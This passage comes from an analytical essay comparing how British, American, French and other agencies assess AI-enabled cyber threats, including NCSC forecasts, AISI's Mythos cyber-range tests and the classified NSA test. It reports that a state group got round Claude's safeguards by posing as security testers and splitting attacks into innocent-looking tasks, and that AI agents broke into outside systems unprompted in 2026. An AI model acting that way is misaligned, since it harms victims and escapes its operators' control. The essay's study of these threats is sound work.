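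The June 2026 warning was about relay services, which some Chinese developers use to reach Anthropic's and OpenAI's models because neither company officially supports users in mainland China. The developer sends a question to the relay, which forwards it to the American company and passes back the answer. The relay's operator can read both, including any source code the developer pasted in. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) lists data leaks and unauthorised transfers abroad among the ministry's concerns.

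That danger is real and evident without the help of an intelligence service, but the ministry has other aims too. Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, argues that its online campaigns are meant to teach citizens about threats and to make them suspicious of foreigners. A warning about relays can both protect a company's code and discourage the use of American models. MLex's *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026) interprets the warning as a sign that official scrutiny is spreading from AI developers to the services that connect users with them.

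In China, a standards committee, TC260, formally writes the requirements and an intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, warns the public, but the two are connected. CNITSEC, a product-testing centre that outside researchers identify as part of the ministry, has drafted standards for TC260. Outsiders can't see how far the ministry shapes the requirements for AI, so China can't be counted as an example of separation.

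### Separate or combined?

The main argument for keeping cyber defence separate from the intelligence services is trust. A company that asks for help after a break-in has to show the agency its logs, its network and its mistakes. An AI developer might also have to explain a method of bypassing its safeguards that still works. The developer has less to fear from sharing this with an agency that does no spying and so has no use for the method.

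An agency like ANSSI also avoids the conflict of a dual mission, since it can tell a software maker about a flaw without ruining an operation of its own. The state as a whole still has to choose between disclosure and secrecy. If the DGSE finds a flaw and keeps it secret, ANSSI may never learn of it. In a combined agency, the defenders at least have a chance to hear about the flaw and argue for disclosure.

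One argument for combining cyber defence and intelligence in a single organisation is speed. A cleared analyst at the NCSC can, in principle, read a GCHQ report on the theft of a model without waiting for another organisation to decide what it may share. An ANSSI analyst depends on the DGSE to pass on such a report, and a delay of a few days matters if the thieves are still copying files. A combined organisation can also share experts. Few people understand both machine learning and how to break into networks, and a small country may not find enough of them for two organisations.

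The French and German record suggests that separation from the intelligence services does little harm to published advice. ANSSI and the BSI published early, specific advice that relied on research anyone can read. Outsiders can't judge whether the same is true of private warnings, where speed matters most, because they can't compare what ANSSI tells a French AI company with what the NCSC tells a British one.

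The argument from trust is also less certain than it sounds, because the leading AI companies contributed to the 2023 guidelines despite GCHQ's role. But commenting on a draft is a small commitment, and a company willing to do that might still hesitate to tell the same agency about an unfixed flaw.

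## Threat analysis, published and private

Engineers without secret evidence could have written most of the agencies' advice on securing AI. Secrets should be more useful for threat assessments, which are judgements, with a stated likelihood, of who may attack, how and with what effect. An agency that reads attackers' messages ought to make better assessments than a company that doesn't. The British NCSC's AI forecasts are the best test of this, because the agency has published them since January 2024 and enough time has passed to check them.

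### How an agency reaches a judgement

Suppose the NCSC wants to know whether criminals are using AI to write ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. GCHQ has intercepted a message in which a gang member boasts that a chatbot wrote the gang's latest ransomware. A security company has found that ransomware on a victim's network and thinks the tidy comments in the code look machine-made. A university team has shown that the chatbot can write such ransomware.

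The three sources seem to agree, but each is weak. Criminals exaggerate, some human programmers write tidy comments, and the university experiment shows only what is possible. The sources may not be independent either. If the security company went looking for AI because of a tip from GCHQ, an analyst who counts both is partly counting the intercept twice. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets the rules for British government analysts, tells them to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, and to consider what follows if an assumption is wrong.

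The analysts then choose a term from a fixed scale. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* gives the percentages for the British scale, and *ICD 203*, a directive for American intelligence analysts, gives those for the American one.

| British term | British range | Nearest American term | American range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
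| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

Readers who haven't seen the table may be surprised that an "unlikely" attack has roughly a one in three chance of happening, which is high enough for a hospital to prepare for it. The words also change when other people repeat them. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that in November 2026 the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that criminals or others would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British infrastructure by 2028. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* calls this "likely", which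 is one step lower.

Likelihood is different from confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. Someone who knows nothing about a coin would put the chance of heads at 50%. Someone who had tossed it a thousand times and got heads about half the time would give the same figure, but with more confidence. The British rules cover confidence too, but neither of the NCSC's first two public assessments of AI includes a confidence rating, so readers can't tell which judgements rest on good evidence.

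Before publication, officials remove anything that would expose sources and methods. When the minister Pat McFadden presented the NCSC's second assessment in May 2025, he said "we are declassifying an intelligence assessment", Tech Monitor reported. In the ransomware example, officials might publish only the judgment that criminals are almost certainly using AI to write basic malware, and leave out the intercept.

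### The forecasts of January 2024

NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* came out on 24 January 2024 and looked two years ahead. The centre expected AI to almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks, mainly by improving methods that attackers already used. It set out how much each kind of attacker would gain:

| Stage of an attack | Leading states | Other capable states, organised crime and firms selling to states | Novices |
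|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing and other deception | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

(Phishing messages trick people into giving up passwords or opening malware, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" in the NCSC's key.)

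The forecast about phishing was sound but hardly new, since Europol, the EU's police agency, had warned in March 2023 that chatbots would help criminals write convincing messages. The NCSC's statement that all types of attacker, including states, were already using AI was more valuable because it came slightly before the best public evidence, although the NCSC gave no names or examples. Three weeks later, Microsoft and OpenAI named five groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea that had used OpenAI's models for tasks such as research and scripting.

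It also judged that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025, and no public case contradicts this.

Its main forecast, about volume and impact, is hard to check. The NCSC counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year, which is consistent with the forecast. But the number then fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, according to techUK. If AI caused the rise to 204, the later fall needs explaining, because the models were still improving. The NCSC doesn't publish how many of these incidents involved AI, and the figures also depend on what victims report and how officials classify it.

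The NCSC followed good practice in the document by stating its main assumption, that there would be no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", and saying that it should be kept under review. But it defined the term as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, so nobody can tell whether or when the assumption has failed.

### The forecasts of May 2025

The second assessment, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, appeared on 7 May 2025. The NCSC wrote that this assessment built on the first, but it did not evaluate its earlier forecasts, though the most important one had changed. In 2024 it saw only a "realistic possibility" that leading states would get help from AI with malware and exploits. Sixteen months later it thought it highly likely that AI's most significant contribution to hacking would be finding flaws and writing exploits for them.

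Events in 2026 support the new judgement, at least on finding flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's head, said big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in one update. The volunteers and companies behind Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. The British government's Project DROMOS used frontier models to search for weaknesses in government systems. It was supposed to last four weeks, but officials extended it to live systems, where it found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

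The other main forecasts have fared less clearly:

| Forecast to 2027 | Likelihood given | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes parts of hacking more effective, so threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | More effective, yes; the count of serious British incidents fell |
| Attackers exploit known flaws even sooner after disclosure | Almost certain | The agencies say this is happening but have published no figures with the claim |
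| More states and other groups gain AI-enabled hacking tools | Highly likely | AI companies' reports of misuse support it |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers, if defences don't improve | Realistic possibility | The NCSC says the threat has outgrown defences; there is no public measure |
| Every defender has access to AI | Remote chance | The NCSC reports a widening gap between strong and weak organisations |

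The NCSC also expected AI to enhance existing techniques rather than create new ones, and has since said that this was right. None of the AI use it observed in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). This judgement covers attackers' use of AI. The NCSC treats attacks on AI systems separately, and said in 2025 that attackers would almost certainly exploit these systems as an additional way in, for example through prompt injection.

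A forecaster can build a good record by avoiding difficult questions. In the May 2025 assessment, the NCSC used "almost certain" or "almost certainly" 19 times, counting repetitions, and "unlikely" once. Many of the near-certain predictions were safe, because few people in 2025 would have doubted that AI would continue to make parts of hacking more efficient, or that organisations would need to keep their security up to date. The NCSC also wrote that "technical surprise is likely", which is true and protects its record whatever happens.

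The NCSC's boldest forecast, and the only one where it used the word "unlikely", was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. It wrote that skilled people would need to stay involved. Six months later, a company provided the first detailed evidence on this.

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. The company said with high confidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. In mid-September it had noticed the group misusing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

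The operators chose the targets themselves. They told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences, and split the attack into small technical requests that each looked innocent on its own. Claude used ordinary hacking tools, connected through the Model Context Protocol, to map a target's network and search it for weaknesses. It wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data it found by likely value.

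Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking in. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

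Anthropic banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities. But it didn't publish any indicators of compromise, which are internet addresses, file hashes and other traces that defenders could have looked for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained. Others pointed out that Anthropic hadn't given its evidence for blaming China. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could.

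The missing indicators mattered more for verification than for defence. The group used mostly common tools, which good security software should already detect. But with the indicators, a security company could have looked for the same activity on its clients' networks and confirmed or disputed Anthropic's account. Outsiders also could not check the 80 to 90% figure, because it depends on how Anthropic defined and counted tactical work. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it is vigilant, but reporting that foreign spies had misused its product for a serious attack was also embarrassing.

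If the account is accurate, the NCSC's "unlikely" forecast of May 2025 still held, because people chose the targets and approved the important steps, but it held by a narrower margin than its wording suggests. The control incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside systems without being told to, cast further doubt on it. They make it harder to argue that an intrusion needs a skilled person at every stage, although the NCSC was forecasting attacks by hostile groups, and these were not.

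The NCSC's table of January 2024 was less accurate. It predicted that until January 2026, AI would give leading states "minimal uplift" in moving through a network after the first break-in. It predicted minimal uplift for criminals too, and none for novice criminals. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to break into networks and extort at least 17 organisations. The next month, Claude did much of the work of moving through networks for GTG-1002.

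### Who sees which part of an attack

An AI company sees its users' prompts and accounts. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could follow the operators' requests almost as they made them, which no victim could have done. It couldn't see what the operators said to each other elsewhere, or what they did with another company's model. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that all of Anthropic's reports omit activity on other models. The most capable attackers may choose other providers, or models they can run themselves, to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the company's figures probably understate what they do.

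The law firm adds that Anthropic found unskilled attackers working at the technical level of much more skilled ones. In May 2025, the NCSC had expected a smaller change, with novices improving from a low base at opportunistic information gathering and disruption. Anthropic saw the larger change in its own logs, and there is no sign that the NCSC saw it first.

Security firms investigate attacks from the victim's side. When a hospital calls one in, the firm's staff can find out which machine the intruder entered first and copy the malware. They can rarely prove that AI wrote it, because working code looks much the same whoever wrote it. An exception is malware that contacts a model while it runs. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described a program whose code contained readable requests for an openly available language model to write its commands. The team linked the program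 with moderate confidence to Russian military intelligence.

A signals intelligence agency may see the attackers' own communications. In the GTG-1002 case, it could have known who ordered the campaign, whether the operators moved to another model after Anthropic banned them, and what their superiors thought of the results. It might also have known of victims that Anthropic could not see.

Governments can publish some of this when they decide it's worth the risk. In August 2025 the NSA and agencies from a dozen other countries issued a joint warning about Chinese state hacking of telecoms networks. They named three Chinese companies that had supplied the hackers and listed addresses for defenders to search for. No agency seems to have published anything similar about GTG-1002. If an agency had stated that its own evidence supported Anthropic's attribution, it would have revealed little and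 settled one of the main disputes.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of six cyber agencies in the Five Eyes countries, including Horne, David Imbordino of the NSA and Nick Andersen, the acting head of CISA, issued a joint warning to business leaders. The agencies wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would fundamentally change both attack and defence, on a timeline of months, not years.

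The statement has no likelihood terms or evidence, and it is unclear who anticipates this or what is expected to happen within months. The leaders may have meant that the models would improve faster than industry expected, which is a forecast about capability, or that attacks would increase, which is a forecast about the behaviour of criminals and foreign states. A business needs to know which they meant, because new capability does not lead to attacks immediately.

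Public measurements already supported the first reading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete alone, based on how long a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and two newer models then did much better than either trend predicted. Over the 20 months between the NCSC's second assessment and the start of 2027, the tasks would become nearly six times longer if their length doubled every eight months, and about 19 times longer if it doubled every 4.7 months.

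Anyone could therefore have learned from public sources that progress was outrunning expectations. The leaders may also have seen results from unreleased models, but nothing in the text depends on such results. As with the guidance on agents, the six signatures probably mattered more to company boards than to security staff. The leaders recommended reducing exposure to the internet, installing updates faster, replacing unsupported systems, restricting access, and rehearsing for a break-in, and they admitted that these actions "are not new".

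By November the expected wave of attacks had not arrived. Horne warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months", a phrase much like June's. Martin reports that officials pointed to the surge in newly discovered flaws, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The attacks may only be delayed, since criminals must first learn of a flaw and then find somebody who hasn't installed the fix, which many organisations take months to do. But if officials can keep renewing a warning about "the coming months", it can never be proved wrong.

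At the same time, the NCSC published its third full assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028 and lists the same mixture of classified, commercial, academic and public sources as before. The centre's tone became more urgent again on 1 December, when Peter Haigh wrote a post for it titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

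### Do the agencies know more?

The agencies' published analysis was at best slightly ahead of public sources. Their clearest success was saying in January 2024 that states were already using AI, weeks before Microsoft and OpenAI gave examples. The shift in May 2025 towards AI's use in finding software flaws was correct and useful, but an attentive reader of the news could have reached the same conclusion. Google had announced in November 2024 that its AI agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database built into most phones, and since 2023 the Pentagon's research agency had been running a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws. The NCSC may also have had secret reasons for the shift.

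Outsiders can't check the judgements that most need secret sources. Horne said in November 2026 that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against British infrastructure and was the country best placed to do it. Evidence of intent might appear in an intercepted message but usually won't be found in a company's logs. China, Russia and Iran deny such accusations. Computer Weekly reports that Horne also said in June that three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure could be traced to hostile states. He gave no list of the attacks, and the share depends on which incidents the NCSC counted and how sure it was of each attribution.

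In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC wrote that AI could generate malware that evades security filters, but only if it was trained on good examples. It saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had collections of malware large enough for this. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which is one of the most capable signals intelligence agencies in the world and presumably knows how much malware it holds. This dual mission gives the NCSC unusual knowledge and a reason not to share it, so the cautious wording could reflect real ignorance about foreign states or a wish to say nothing about Britain.

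The classified versions may be more substantial than the public ones. Officials remove the names, dates and cases that would let a reader distinguish inside knowledge from a sensible guess. The NCSC could make its work easier to judge, without exposing anything secret, by listing its old forecasts with the likelihood it gave each one and what happened. It could also say which failures it cannot explain in public. Readers could then check whether events it calls "highly likely" happen 80 to 90% of the time.

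### Sharing in private

An agency can privately share a warning that it won't publish, most simply through an automated service. Organisations that join the NCSC's free Early Warning service register their internet addresses, and the centre compares these with lists of suspicious activity, some of which aren't commercially available. A hospital might learn that one of its computers has been contacting a criminal server without learning how anyone identified the server.

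This is one of the few private routes with published figures. techUK reports that enrolment rose by 52% in the year to August 2026 and that the NCSC sent more than 50 million matched events. The NCSC notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026). The figures cover all kinds of attack, so they don't show how much of the information concerned AI. The government has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, in which the NCSC would supply threat intelligence to defensive AI agents built by companies and open-source developers.

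The NSA does something similar for military suppliers through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, set up in 2020. One of the centre's free services blocks a supplier's computers from connecting to websites that the NSA considers malicious. The NSA can block a site without explaining why. Hundreds of companies have joined the centre's programmes, but the agency hasn't published what it tells AI developers there, or how often. A start-up that sells an AI model to hospitals and has no military business would not normally qualify for the supplier services.

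Some warnings need to be explained to a person. Governments can give selected company staff security clearances and brief them on classified reports, and the NCSC's Industry 100 scheme brings in company experts to work there part-time. Briefings work best when the cleared person can act on them alone. Suppose an AI company's head of security learns in a classified briefing that a foreign service has recruited one of the company's engineers. She may not be allowed to tell the manager who controls the engineer's access, in which case she has to find another reason to restrict it or ask the agency for a version she can pass on.

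Unclassified warnings usually carry a traffic-light marking, which tells recipients how far they may spread them:

- **Red:** only the individual recipients may have it.
- **Amber:** recipients may tell people in their organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- **Green:** recipients may share it within their professional community but not publicly.
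- **Clear:** anyone may have it.

The system relies on trust. A company that forwards an amber warning to a journalist usually breaks no secrecy law, but it may not receive future warnings.

The government also needs information from companies. On 14 January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, after two exercises with AI companies and other partners in which about 150 specialists took part. The playbook lists what a company should report after an attack on an AI system, such as how it noticed the attack and which parts of the system were affected. It also explains how CISA would remove identifying details and share the lessons. Reporting is voluntary, and a company's lawyers may still advise against it. They had more reason to do so in autumn 2025, when Congress let the main legal protections for sharing such information lapse for six weeks. CISA also lost about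 a third of its staff that year. Neither CISA nor the companies seem to have published how many reports have been made under the playbook.

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies have long had such centres, where competitors warn each other about attacks. An AI centre could have told other developers within hours which accounts and methods GTG-1002 was using, before the group moved to another model. It is unclear from public documents whether the centre has begun passing on warnings, or whether the NSA would contribute.

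## One AI model tested in secret and in public

Nobody outside government can compare the NCSC's public forecasts with its secret ones, but tests of AI models allow a closer comparison between public and secret work. In 2026, US intelligence agencies tried one of Anthropic's Mythos models on classified systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tried a Mythos model that year, on simulated networks, and published its results.

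Anthropic announced the first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations early access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could secure their own systems first. About 40 organisations had access in April, and Anthropic had publicly named only 12 of them (Katz, 2026, *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning*). The NSA was reportedly one of the others.

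### What Warner and an unnamed official said

The classified test became public on 11 June, when Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, mentioned it in passing at a banking committee hearing. He was arguing that developers should have to let the government test frontier models before release. He said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and named General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, as his source.

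The Economist quoted the remark, and social media users turned it into a report that somebody had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that Warner was talking about a red-team exercise by the government's own testers. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said he should have added caveats to the quotation. He thought the result had surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions".

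On 23 June a US official gave AP a narrower account of the test, on condition of anonymity:

| | Warner | The official |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the information | A conversation with Rudd | Not stated |
| What Mythos did | "Broke into" systems | Found vulnerabilities |
| Which systems | "Almost all" classified systems | "Highly sensitive and secure" ones, number not stated |
| How long it took | Hours | Hours to find certain vulnerabilities; no time given for exploiting them |

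The main difference is between finding a flaw and using it. Suppose the model finds that a classified server storing satellite photographs runs an old program with a known vulnerability. To break in, the model would also have to exploit the vulnerability on that particular server, where another safeguard might block the attempt. A red team would report the vulnerability in either case, but the photographs are at much greater risk if the model can break in.

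The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested. The official told AP that finding flaws within hours did not mean the model could exploit them in that time. The model may have exploited them later, or human testers may have done so with its help. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that an official also told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. That contradicts Warner's account more directly, but it leaves unclear what Rudd had said.

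To choose between the accounts, a reader would need to know:

- how many systems the testers tried, and how many Mythos entered
- what access and information it had at the start, since classified networks are normally cut off from the internet
- how much of the work people or other software did
- whether the people defending those systems were watching and free to respond
- how long a human team or an older model had needed for the same job

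None of this is public. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to AP. The White House and the Defense Department had not responded when Reuters published *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026).

The official's version is probably closer to the truth. Warner was summarising a conversation in one sentence and could easily have lost the distinction between "broke into" and "found ways into", which matters to specialists. But an anonymous correction is weak evidence too. Warner wanted compulsory testing, which a frightening result would support, and officials had an obvious reason to reassure people about classified networks. Officials also had a reason to stress the danger, because the administration had just restricted Anthropic's newest models on national security grounds. Even the milder account is worrying, since the owners of these systems presumably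 thought they had secured them.

### Which Mythos it was

"Mythos" could mean at least three things by the time Warner spoke. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it, and a later checkpoint can be much more capable than an earlier one with the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview from the stronger version that Anthropic gave to Glasswing participants on 7 April. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, two days before the hearing.

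AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview and published results for the first in April and for a newer one in May. AISI doesn't say in its posts whether either was the Glasswing version, but Epoch AI assumes the newer one was. Some commentators had concluded that Mythos was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Epoch AI attributes part of the confusion to tests of the early checkpoint.

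The NSA most likely used the Glasswing version of Mythos Preview in the classified test, though this is an inference. The official said the testing took place through Project Glasswing, which began with Mythos Preview, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the NSA was using that model. Parts of the NSA had Mythos 5 by mid-June, according to Defense One. But unless the agency had Mythos 5 before its release, it would have had only two days to test the model on classified systems, brief the general and have him tell a senator.

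If so, the fairest British result to compare with the American one is from May. AISI's April report, though better known, probably describes a weaker model.

### How AISI's test worked

AISI uses two kinds of hacking test. One is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each challenge tests a particular skill. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

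A real attack requires many such skills in the right order, so AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several computers with planted weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, groups the steps into nine milestones and describes the final aim as taking sensitive data from a protected internal database.

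The model starts with access to the network, an instruction to attack it and standard security software. It chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, without a person directing each step. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. No model can process that much text at once, so the software running the model condenses earlier work during the attempt.

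Counting steps gives a model credit for partial progress. A model that completes 30 steps and one that stops after two have both failed to take over the network, but only the first is close. Because some steps are harder than others, a model that completes twice as many isn't necessarily twice as good.

### The results of April and May

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. The table combines AISI's two reports:

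| Model | The Last Ones: full completions | The Last Ones: average steps | Cooling Tower: full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 | None |
| Mythos Preview, April report | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Shown only in a chart | None |
| Mythos Preview, May report | 6 of 10 | Shown only in a chart | 3 of 10 |

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, involves the computers that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the section made up of ordinary office computers, so AISI warned against concluding from the result that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

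Ten attempts is a small sample, so with three successes the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three completions to six is also weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time by chance. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had done, and this strengthens the case that it was better.

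Much of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 in average steps completed came from the runs in which it got past the difficult middle of the attack and finished it. Three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed in April, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

AISI expects a larger token budget would have produced better results, since the model was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens. A rich attacker could pay for more tokens. AISI reports how many tokens the model processed but not how many hours it took, so readers can't use these results to check whether "hours" was a reasonable figure for the classified test.

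By May the simpler tests had become too easy. AISI's set of self-contained tasks included six that would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. AISI acknowledged that it had little data on how long these six tasks take people and that the newest models were at the limit of what the set could measure.

### What the simulation left out

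AISI explained in both reports that the ranges are easier to attack than most real networks. They have no security staff to notice an intruder and respond, and they lack defensive software that is common in companies. A model is also not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. On a real network, a clumsy action in step four could get the intruder thrown out, but in The Last Ones the model can try something else and still reach step 32.

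AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had been given access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The evidence supports this narrow conclusion. AISI also planned to build ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond to an attack, partly because ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

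The classified test should have been most useful for filling these gaps. It used real systems that hold government secrets, which are presumably better defended than a small company's. If Mythos broke into them while defenders were trying to stop it, the American test resolved the question AISI had left open. If the testers instead gave Mythos a description of each system and asked it to look for mistakes, they measured its ability to review software and settings, which is a different skill from getting past a defender.

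### AISI and the NCSC

AISI is a civilian body within DSIT, the ministry behind the British code of practice. It doesn't gather intelligence, but it works closely with the NCSC. According to the May report, AISI measures how quickly AI's hacking ability is improving to help governments prepare, then works with organisations such as the NCSC that publish advice for businesses. AISI and the NCSC also co-wrote a post on how AI could help defenders, which AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.

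Alongside the Mythos results, AISI gave familiar advice. It recommended regular updates, access controls, secure settings and thorough logging, and directed readers to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme for protection against common attacks. In an open letter described in techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, ministers told businesses to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against any others. The test gave the NCSC little basis for more specific advice because a range without defenders can show that weak networks are in danger, but not which additional defences would stop Mythos.

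Katz reports that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through AISI, the civilian tester. The NSA, by contrast, seems to have had its own arrangement with Anthropic. GCHQ may have used its access to run classified tests of its own. If it did, Britain seems more open than America partly because of which tests people happened to hear about.

AISI doesn't publish everything either. Its two posts contain scores, charts and caveats, but not the records of what Mythos did at each step or a copy of the simulated network. There are good reasons to withhold both, since a full record of a successful run could help an attacker, and developers could train a model on a published network until it scored well without becoming any better at hacking elsewhere. Some smaller omissions are harder to explain. Epoch AI had to read several of AISI's figures off charts, and it left the Mythos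 result on Cooling Tower out of its index because AISI reported the number of completions but not the average number of steps.

Outsiders also can't tell what else AISI passes to the NCSC. The NCSC might reasonably receive the complete records, including any methods Mythos used that AISI's staff hadn't expected. A business that reads the NCSC's advice can't tell whether any of it came from those records.

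### What outsiders could do with the results

Epoch AI, which had no part in the test, soon combined AISI's results with other benchmarks, about 15 in all, to compare Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that the Glasswing version was about seven months ahead of that trend, and plausibly between three and 13 months ahead. AISI's ranges were among the tests that contributed most to that lead. Anyone who thinks the ranges are unrealistic can leave them out and see how much the estimate changes.

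Nobody can compare the classified result with another model's, because it has no number attached and no other model's result on the same systems has been published. Epoch AI found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but it was unsure how much better the model was at finding flaws, because earlier models were already good at that and Glasswing had paid for a great deal of extra searching. This uncertainty matters because the official credited Mythos only with finding flaws. An older and more widely available model might have found many of the same ones, in which case the result would be better evidence of the state of the classified systems than of Mythos's abilities.

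More than 100 security specialists wrote a letter about the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, AP reports. They said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Many of them regularly used other models for security work. They were also asking the government to give defenders the restricted models back, so they had a reason to play down what set Mythos apart.

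The speed that Warner described should also be compared with that of human testers, who have broken into military systems within hours. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported that a team of two had taken one hour to get into a weapon system and one day to gain full control of it. "Hours" would be alarming if the NSA's red teams had previously needed weeks for the classified systems that Mythos examined, but a modest improvement if they had usually needed a day.

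The public test is harder to repeat than an attack on a published cipher. Biham and Shamir needed only the text of DES to examine its tables, but a university that wanted to repeat AISI's work would need the simulated network and permission to use Mythos. AISI repeated its own test with a newer checkpoint, and others reanalysed its figures. These checks were less independent than a second laboratory's test would have been, but they showed that a model's abilities could change noticeably under the same name. If the NSA's result had become outdated a month later, outsiders would not have known.

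AISI also needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and a developer that disliked its reports could become less cooperative. In June, a US government directive cut off AISI's access to Mythos, according to Straight Arrow. An official said that the NSA's red teams could no longer use Mythos either, because their authority to do so came through Glasswing. One of Defense One's sources thought that the agency might keep earlier versions under existing arrangements.

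The NSA may have had more help from Anthropic than AISI did. The *Financial Times* reported that about six of the company's engineers were working at the agency to apply Mythos to intelligence work (summarised in Small Wars Journal, 2026). It is unknown whether they took part in the red-team exercise. If they did, the result would show what Mythos can do with its developers' help, which few attackers could get.

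These doubts don't matter very much to the people who run the classified systems. They can read the full report, fix what Mythos found and run the test again, and repairing a flaw is a benefit even if the public never hears of it. AISI's test had no such direct benefit, because the flaws in The Last Ones were put there on purpose.

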